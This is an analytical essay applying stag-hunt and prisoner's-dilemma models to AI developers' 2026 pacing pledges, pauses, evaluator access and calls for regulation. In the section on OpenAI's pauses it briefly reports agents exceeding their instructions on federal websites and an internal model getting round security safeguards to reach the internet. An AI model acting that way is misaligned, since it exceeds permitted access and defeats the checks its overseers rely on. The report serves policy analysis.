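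Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in June that nobody should try to slow AI's self-improvement, and that as many people as possible should have access to it instead. President Trump rejected pacing because he thought it would give China an advantage. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September he called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy".

### What "I will slow if you do" reveals

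The developer in the previous sections has prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 80 for racing alone, 50 for mutual restraint, 20 for mutual racing and −10 for holding back alone. It would gain 30 if everyone slowed down instead of racing. It could honestly say "I will slow if you do", and it would keep its word as long as its rivals could catch it cheating and respond in time.

A developer's refusal to slow down unless its rivals do too also doesn't show whether it has stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma preferences, because players in both games would rather race than hold back against a rival that races. A demand for verification doesn't show this either, because developers in both games want to check on their rivals for fear of being left behind.

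The two kinds of developer would choose differently only if each could race without its rivals racing too. If the rivals had already stopped and could not restart, the prisoner's dilemma developer would race, because racing alone would get it 80 and stopping would get it 50. The stag hunt developer in the worked example would stop, because racing alone would get it only 40. An offer to slow down is therefore evidence for a stag hunt only if the developer making it would still hold back when it could safely race alone.

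The main statements compare the payoffs as follows.

| Statement | Condition for restraint | Payoffs compared | Does it show R > T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A trusted project is close to AGI | S and P | No |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every company and country pauses | R and P | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Other leading developers verifiably slow down | R and P | No |
| Employees, July 2026 | None, since they ask only for the tools | None directly | No |
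| Amodei, September 2026 | Others coordinate (except on evaluators) | Mainly R and P | Not clearly |
| Musk, September 2026 | None given | None | No |
| Amodei, November 2026 | He concludes that AI can't be built safely | Stopping and racing, whatever others do | Only in that case |

If the speakers are sincere, most of these statements rule out Deadlock, the game in which both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. This matters because no agreement could help developers in Deadlock. But it doesn't settle the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and the proponents of the stag hunt.

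The Charter is unusual because it covers what OpenAI would do if it were behind, which is to help a trusted rival instead of racing against it. If OpenAI meant this promise, it preferred to stop racing even if that rival did not hold back. This suggests that OpenAI cared more about whether the winner could be trusted than about being the winner. But OpenAI would decide which rivals to trust, and the promise did not cover what it would do if it were ahead.

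Amodei's November statement comes closest to passing the test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not make this depend on what anyone else did. By his account, then, Anthropic would be in Harmony if the risk were high enough, meaning restraint would be best whatever its rivals did. At the risk he currently sees, he does not want to stop, so we can't tell from the promise whether Anthropic would race if its rivals slowed down.

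### Evidence on both sides

Some of what Amodei wrote in September indirectly supports premise 3. He warned against dismissing the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and said that every leading company should act as if it had happened to them. A leader who thinks this is less likely to believe that his own company could safely race alone, and that belief can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

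He also thinks mutual restraint has become more valuable. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models are far more useful for this research, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, developers could have moved from Deadlock to a stag hunt in three years without anyone's values changing.

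Amodei's remark about international limits on AI that improves itself, quoted by ABC News, is more suggestive. He wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" while potentially making AI much safer. A country that believed this even when its rival was sure to slow down would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. But Amodei was describing an agreement under which both sides would slow down, so he may only have been comparing that agreement with the present race.

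Anthropic's June statement contains evidence for the opposite view. Favaro and Clark described a prisoner's dilemma when they wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continued while others paused could take the lead. They may have had other developers in mind, since they also worried that a "bad actor" might use a slowdown to jump ahead in secret. In that case, Anthropic could have stag hunt preferences but fear that some of its rivals do not, though a developer with prisoner's dilemma preferences would say the same about its rivals.

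The employees who signed in July disagreed about which game they were playing. Seventy of them left public comments, which akrolsmir also copied. Chang Sun of OpenAI worried that everyone would rush "out of fear of what other actors will do", which is the stag hunt explanation for racing. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in the United States, China and the labs saw that the others also wanted to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. If the race is a stag hunt, creating common knowledge is a good reason to sign a public letter, even a non-binding one.

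But Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that individual companies and countries by default have an interest in going as fast as they can, even if that is not in humanity's interest. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, thought competition rewarded whoever would accept the most risk. Jain and Wolfe describe something closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt. The commenters are a small, self-selected group, and most do not decide how fast their companies go.

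Howard suggested a stricter test in a thread that Willison (2026) reposted in June. He argued that if the company with the best model really wants a slowdown, it should let everyone else use that model but forbid its own staff to use it for research on more advanced AI. He thought the frontier would then stop advancing. Anthropic, which he considered the leader at the time, was using its top model for such research.

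This test is too strict to identify a stag hunt. Howard's rule would require the leader to hold back while its rivals used its model to catch up. A developer in a stag hunt would refuse, because it holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same. Failing the test shows that a company is not in Harmony, but Anthropic had claimed to be in Harmony only if AI could not be built safely.

### Restraint at home and a lead abroad

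Amodei's position on China is harder to reconcile with a stag hunt. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips.

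Anthropic had already taken this position after the 2025 Paris AI summit, when it said that democracies needed to keep the lead. In June 2026 Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's idea of cooperation as mainly an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

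Wanting a lead does not prove a country would race against a rival that held back. Export controls can be defensive, since a country that fears being cheated is safer if its rival would need longer to catch up. But they can also help a country that wants to win, and the rival can't easily tell which purpose they serve, which is the security dilemma Jervis described.

A slowdown that preserves one side's lead may also be unattractive to the other. The nuclear test moratorium left the Soviet Union behind in warheads and may have been unattractive to it for that reason. Chinese leaders might likewise prefer mutual racing to a pause that kept them in second place, even if American leaders preferred mutual restraint to racing alone. Amodei compares a limit on self-improving AI to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. For the comparison to hold, China would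 have to believe that the limit left it secure.

The same leader could therefore be in a stag hunt with American companies and a prisoner's dilemma with China. In the model used earlier, with V and C both 100, suppose a developer values mutual restraint at 90 when its rival is an American company with similar values, and at 20 when its rival is an authoritarian state. It prefers mutual restraint to racing alone if the risk from racing alone is above 5% with the American rival, or above 40% with the authoritarian one. If it put the risk at 25%, and a second racer added nothing to the danger, it would be in a stag hunt with the American company and a prisoner's dilemma with the authoritarian state. The numbers are illustrative, but the lower value for restraint with an authoritarian state fits what Amodei has written about each kind of rival.

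It also fits some of the employees' comments. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that coordination between American labs was feasible and could be straightforward, but that an arms race with China was a much larger threat. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the option of pacing but thought the United States should not slow down while its competitors kept advancing.

American companies could then slow down together only as far as their lead over China allowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the lead would last, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

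Lifland wants to pause AI research and development immediately, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. Development would resume only if China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. A player with stag hunt preferences might behave this way if it thought it could risk moving first. Amodei would protect the lead throughout, which makes sense for a player that does not expect reassurance to work, but also for one that wants to win.

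Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, and asks why a country would still control the AI it built if that AI were powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. The more seriously Amodei takes loss of control, the less he should value a lead. He can answer that careful developers are much less likely to lose control, but that answer also makes racing alone look safer to any developer that considers itself careful.

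Another reason Amodei gives for wanting to be ahead is that other companies would feel more pressure to follow Anthropic's example of good safety practice if it were the leading company. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. If he believes Anthropic's leadership makes everyone safer, winning is worth more to him and his threshold for preferring restraint is higher.

### Publicity, share sales and costs

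Sceptics see commercial motives behind the offers. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public on the promise of an enormous market. Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the shares were trading by late November.

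Other writers think slowing down would be good business. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the call for pacing may be sincere, but argues that pacing would also give the leading labs useful time to reduce the "overhangs" that advances in their models have created.

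A motive of this kind would make the offers sincere in one sense, since the companies would want everyone to slow down. But the motive would fit a prisoner's dilemma better than a stag hunt, because a firm in a cartel usually profits even more if it cheats. A slowdown also tends to favor whoever is ahead when it begins, so Anthropic's enthusiasm in September is weak evidence of what it would have accepted if it had been in third place.

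In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July statement as a Google engineer, believes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that critics who look for ulterior motives find this frightening to accept. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June statement. The July signatories also had less to gain from publicity than a chief executive would. Of the 1,134 who signed on the first day, 267 withheld their names, which suggests that some thought signing might harm them.

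Companies have also accepted risks and losses. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a policy that the president then denounced, while his administration was restricting the release of their models. OpenAI said it would hold off on selling shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

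These sacrifices make it less likely that the offers are only publicity, but they don't show which developers would keep racing if their rivals slowed down. A developer with prisoner's dilemma preferences would make the same sacrifices to persuade its rivals to slow down. Admitting embedded evaluators is more informative, since a company that wanted to race in secret should be reluctant to do it, but evaluators wouldn't stop a company that was willing to race openly.

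## Did developers hold back after their leaders called for it?

Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly backed slower AI development in September 2026. If their companies were in a stag hunt, and each leader believed the other three, the companies should have held back. The twelve weeks after Amodei's September essay are therefore a rough test of the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in that time, but the industry did not visibly slow down.

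### What would count as restraint

To measure restraint, we would have to know how fast each company could have gone, and only the companies have much idea of that. Outsiders mostly see releases, announced delays and spending.

Release dates can make a company seem to have held back less or more than it did. A company that released a model in October had probably begun work on it before the leaders spoke. And a company that postpones a release while it keeps training the model and using it internally has not slowed down. It has lengthened the lag between development and deployment, which makes secret racing more attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

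The reason for a delay matters too. In the stag hunt argument, a developer holds back because it expects its rivals to hold back as well. A company that stops work because its own model has misbehaved might have stopped whatever its rivals were doing.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributed the pause to an internal model that got round security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would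 resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

The decision followed trouble with OpenAI's own models. The company had also halted development in July, after the Hugging Face break-in and well before Altman endorsed pacing. So OpenAI will sometimes stop, at least for a while, even when its rivals carry on. That looks more like Harmony than a stag hunt. We can't tell from its pauses whether it would go more slowly if it trusted Google and Anthropic to do the same.

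### Anthropic's steps in November

Anthropic's restraint was more deliberate. On 30 November Amodei announced several voluntary steps, which Parekh reports he called experiments, not permanent commitments:

- **A 14-day wait.** For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work.
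- **A later start.** Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January.
- **Staff transfers.** It had moved dozens of technical staff from teams that build models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
- **Fewer releases.** It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
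- **Limited internal use.** It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He also did not make the delay depend on what OpenAI or Google did.

It is unclear how much these steps slow Anthropic down. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. The table gives the paper's median or central estimates, which are very uncertain.

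| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The middle columns are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's. Both used the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait, using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September for gaining an extra year or two, but on these figures a 14-day wait would gain about a tenth of a year.

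Lifland thinks the late start to pretraining matters even less. He estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he considers this figure slightly too low. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a company can start a training run six weeks late and make up most of the lost time with better methods.

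If Lifland is right, though, the delay is a weak signal to rivals, because a company that meant to race would lose little by waiting three days. Moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build models is probably a bigger sacrifice, but outsiders would find it hard to check. Investors don't seem to have thought the announcement would cost Anthropic much, since its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though the rise may have had other causes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

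Some of the steps also serve Anthropic's interests. Tighter security makes its models harder for rivals to steal, so it protects the company's lead as well as the public. While general releases are on hold, rivals can learn less about how capable its internal models are.

Anthropic adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose on every frontier company. The Straits Times takes the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep up with competitors. A developer with either stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma preferences would accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too, so the difference doesn't show which Anthropic has.

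It is harder to explain why Anthropic waited at all. In either game, a developer that expects its rivals to race does better by racing. Perhaps Anthropic gave up so little by taking these steps that they were worthwhile whatever its rivals did. The steps may also have been a first move meant to draw others in, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) interprets them.

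The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He initially took Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised the lower speed to 85 km/h.

### What the evaluators found

Anthropic also kept its September promise to admit embedded evaluators. CyberScoop reports that the AI-testing nonprofit METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have "employee-like access". Altman had said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but such a promise does little to reassure rivals until the evaluators are working inside the company and reporting their findings.

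METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic's rivals therefore got some of the openness that advocates of reassurance recommend, but they learned from it that Anthropic was speeding up.

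Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might have helped other developers accelerate. Arms inspections raise a similar problem, but it is worse here because Anthropic wanted to keep secret how to develop AI faster.

METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its leader's call. The estimate covers October, before most of the November steps, and AI tools can speed up research without anyone deciding to hurry. But if better tools doubled a company's speed and safety research did not keep up, pacing would require the company to give up some of the added speed, as the 14-day wait does to a small extent.

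### Releases and money

On 29 September, within days of pausing training, OpenAI introduced a range of products, including a personal assistant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes them as designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. OpenAI could launch them without breaking its pause because they could run on existing models. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, although it had put off selling shares to the public.

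Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to ABC News. In its leaked prospectus, Basu reports, the company had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could endanger humanity. The share sale is poor evidence of what the company decided after September, because share sales take a long time to prepare and the money can pay for serving customers as well as for training new models. But the sale may affect the payoffs, because a company whose shareholders expect rapid growth loses more by holding back, which makes racing alone look better than mutual restraint.

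### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The companies did sign one joint agreement that autumn. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

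1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They should also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

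None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A bad audit might lead to a delay, but a company whose controls worked well could go as fast as it liked and still comply with the accord.

The accord is also voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

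Private audit findings may help a board run its company more safely, but they don't reassure rivals, because Google learns nothing about OpenAI's speed from an audit that only OpenAI's directors see. The most useful part of the accord for a stag hunt may be the companies' promise to meet regularly and work out safety standards. Those meetings could eventually produce an agreement about pace, although the signatories have not promised one.

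### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two companies had changed their safety policies well before that autumn because of what their rivals might do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. Under the new version, it may relax its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

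Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how the company dropped a commitment that could have prevented a release. Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the rest sprinted.

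OpenAI's clause keeps its stricter safeguards in place unless a rival does something careless. But Anthropic removed its commitment because it expected rivals to race, without waiting for any particular release.

We would expect both changes from developers in a stag hunt who fear their rivals. Such a developer would be foolish to bind itself to unconditional restraint.

But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also avoid binding itself, and would like a policy that let it blame its rivals when it loosened its safeguards. OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions for loosening them are met, and with several competitors it may not have to wait long for one to be careless. The requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits the damage, although the least careful company still sets the minimum for everyone else.

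Anthropic's conduct in November doesn't fit Kaplan's reasoning well. Its competitors were still advancing quickly, yet it accepted a delay that none of them had matched. Either its leaders had become more worried since February, or they thought small unilateral steps were worthwhile even if large ones were not.

### Why there was so little restraint

The lack of a general slowdown is only weak evidence that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. Suppose someone began the autumn thinking the two games equally likely. They also thought that developers in a stag hunt had a 30% chance of trusting one another enough to slow down by December, and that developers in a prisoner's dilemma had none. Seeing no slowdown should then reduce their confidence in the stag hunt from 50% to about 41%. The 30% is a guess, but the figure should not be high, because students in laboratory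 experiments often fail to coordinate even when they know that everyone has stag hunt payoffs.

Temptation could explain what happened. A company that wanted its rivals to slow down while it continued would have endorsed pacing in general terms and kept launching products. OpenAI did both, though it also paused training. The description fits Anthropic less well, but Anthropic could have hoped that small, well-publicised sacrifices would encourage Congress to restrain its competitors.

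Distrust explains the same behaviour. Kaplan's remark shows that at least one company expected its rivals to race. Anthropic may also have given its rivals reason to distrust it. It wants to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz objects that this also encourages them to race to superintelligence. If the leader slows down a little but still tries to stay ahead, a rival may reasonably wonder how much has changed.

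Distrust would have been hard to overcome because there was so little to verify. The September endorsements set no speed limit, so nobody could say whether a company that kept releasing models had broken its word. In June Anthropic had offered to slow down only if it could verify that other leading developers had done so, and it warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). By December that condition had not been met, so Anthropic would have had no reason to slow down much further even if its offer was sincere.

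Legal risk is a weaker explanation. Antitrust law may have discouraged the companies from agreeing on a pace, but each could still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did.

The companies also had to think about developers outside any agreement, especially those in China. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A lead that short is a good reason not to stop for two years, but it hardly justifies refusing a six-week delay, which would use up less than a quarter of even a six-month lead. Fear of China could explain why nobody stopped, but it doesn't explain why other American companies didn't at least match what Anthropic had done.

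Developers may not have had time to hold back, since Anthropic's announcement and 5 December are only five days apart. Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI published its own proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. A limit on capability would not limit speed, since companies could still race to reach it.

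Rivals may have until at least January to respond before Anthropic begins its next large training run. If OpenAI or Google adopted a similar delay while it had a chance to overtake Anthropic, that would be some of the best evidence yet for premise 3. A decision to press ahead would be much harder to interpret, because a company might do so either because the lead tempted it or because it doubted Anthropic's restraint.

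## Why would developers who need only reassurance ask for binding rules?

In the essay that announced Anthropic's November steps, Amodei also asked lawmakers to impose similar steps on every frontier company. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements in September. This is odd behaviour for players in a stag hunt, who need no penalties once they believe their rivals will hold back, because none of them would gain by racing alone. Asking for penalties suggests that at least one developer would. President Trump was puzzled for a different reason. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he questioned why the industry's leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

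There are at least seven possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Developers are in a prisoner's dilemma | They want heavy penalties for rivals and loopholes for themselves |
| The speaker would hold back but doubts that some rivals would | It accepts strict rules for itself and cares most that no rival escapes them |
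| Law would make restraint the safer bet | Clear common rules with mild penalties are enough for it |
| Antitrust law forbids a private agreement | Permission to make one is enough for it |
| Leaders want protection from their own investors | They ask for more as investors gain power over them |
| Large companies want to burden small ones | They resist exemptions for small firms |
| The calls are for show | Support fades when a bill might pass |

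### What a penalty does in a stag hunt

Penalties help in a stag hunt unless the players already trust each other. In the worked example, a developer has to be 67% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose a law imposes a penalty F on any developer that races. The payoff from racing is then 40 − F against a rival that holds back and −10 − F against one that races, so the confidence the developer needs falls to (20 − F)/30. The table compares this developer with the prisoner's dilemma developer from earlier sections, which gains 30 by racing, whatever its rival does.

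| Penalty for racing | Stag hunt developer holds back if | Prisoner's dilemma developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 67% sure of its rival | Races |
| 5 | More than 50% sure | Races |
| 10 | More than 33% sure | Races |
| 25 | Always | Races |
| 35 | Always | Holds back |

Any penalty above 5 makes restraint the risk-dominant choice for a developer with stag hunt preferences, and if both developers then hold back, neither pays it. Such a developer therefore has a good reason to ask for a law. The penalty here is an expected one, so if regulators would catch only one racer in five, the fine would have to be five times as large.

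Support for a law that binds everyone doesn't show which game a developer is in, since developers in a prisoner's dilemma and in a stag hunt both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would most like a law that bound everyone else, because it could then race alone and get 80 instead of 50. A developer in a stag hunt would get only 40 by racing alone, so it has no reason to want an exemption.

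### What the companies have asked for

The companies' positions have changed a lot in two years. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from suing before any harm had occurred, and then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

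A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law about transparency. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI did not and instead asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic moved slowly. In 2023 and 2024 he thought the dangers were still too vague to write good rules against, and that a premature law might create pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He expected transparency to produce the evidence for better laws later. By June 2026 he thought the dangers had arrived, above all in cybersecurity, and he wanted government to treat frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft.

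| Law or proposal | Who is bound | How outsiders check | What happens to a violator | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Audits | Lawsuits, mainly after harm | None |
| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety plans and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | None |
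| Amodei, June 2026 | Developers of models above a threshold of computing power | Tests by qualified third parties, and incident reports | Government can block or deter deployment | None |
| Amodei, November 2026 | All frontier companies | Tests, incident reports and embedded evaluators | Government can also block training and internal use | A waiting period, and limits on the industry's rate of progress |

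The June tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. The November principles would cover more of what companies do internally. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could stop the training or the internal use through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

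Amodei had considered limiting the rate of progress by capping the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. Parekh (2026) reports in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers to block models that reach a given level of capability without matching safety and security. A cap would slow careful and careless companies alike, while a capability threshold rewards a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that this threshold, combined with the power to block training, comes close to a licence to train.

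OpenAI has asked for less. In its September post, it called for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared ways to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). It also supported international work on when development should "slow or stop". But Parekh notes that the essay Altman and Brockman published in November mentions no government role, waiting period or enforcement.

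Other leaders want different things. Hassabis has proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Musk suggested that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's new models, because they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to keep each other honest. His idea would provide verification without penalties, which is roughly what players in a pure stag hunt would need. Zuckerberg and Huang oppose a coordinated slowdown, and Huang told reporters that "we don't need any new laws".

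### Temptation, doubt and misjudgement

Amodei says he wants legislation because he doubts some of his rivals. He wrote in November that even if Anthropic and most other frontier companies were completely safe, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. This is consistent with a developer having stag hunt preferences but suspecting that another developer does not.

It is reasonable to suspect that at least one developer would race, since Meta's chief executive has publicly declined to take part in restraint. Suppose Anthropic needed to be 67% sure that all its rivals would hold back, and thought there was an even chance that Meta would race. Even with complete trust in the other companies, it could be only 50% sure. Reassurance can't fix this if Meta prefers to race, but a law could if its penalties were large enough to deter Meta.

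Zuckerberg denies there is a problem to solve. He argues that companies face significant liability for harm, so each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to go only as fast as it safely can. In the terms used earlier, he thinks the companies are in Harmony. But liability deters a company only if people would survive to sue and the company could afford to pay, so it deters ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes.

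A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also say that it worried about one defector, so the loopholes in a developer's proposals are a better test of its motives. Amodei's June proposal gave the government power over deployment but not over internal training, so a company could still have raced ahead with unreleased models. That gap would have been most useful to a company with strong internal models, such as Anthropic, and in November Amodei proposed to close it. This suggests that Anthropic does not want to race alone, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic could still argue over the details of a real bill, where loopholes are usually found.

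Tests could also help by correcting developers' beliefs about their own safety, rather than by punishing them. In an earlier example, two developers each preferred to race alone because each wrongly thought itself the safer one. If credible outside testers convinced both that they had the same 30% risk, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. Voluntary tests could do the same, but a developer confident of its own care might not submit to them. Amodei's comparison with aviation fits this explanation well, since airlines don't want their aircraft to crash either.

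If the companies only wanted a law to settle what everyone expects of everyone else, they could ask for something much milder than what Amodei has requested. Drivers keep to one side of the road mainly because they expect other drivers to, and a small fine is enough to deal with those who don't. OpenAI's list of shared tests and measures is closer to that milder request. A government that can stop a company's training run has far more power than it would need just to make restraint the safer choice, so Amodei presumably expects somebody to be tempted to abandon restraint, or to make a serious mistake.

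### Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Competing companies generally can't legally agree to offer customers less. A promise to hold back if others do might count as such an agreement, so developers might want legislation because they can't legally reassure each other by exchanging promises.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They say the agreement was mostly made on the day the essay appeared and the other leaders endorsed it, but they also cite the employees' statement from July as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

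The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to something, and the September endorsements were vague. But if a court accepted their argument, it would become legally dangerous for developers to reassure one another in public, as a stag hunt requires.

The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Developers who want only reassurance may therefore ask for binding law because they can lawfully lobby for a common speed limit even if they can't lawfully agree on one.

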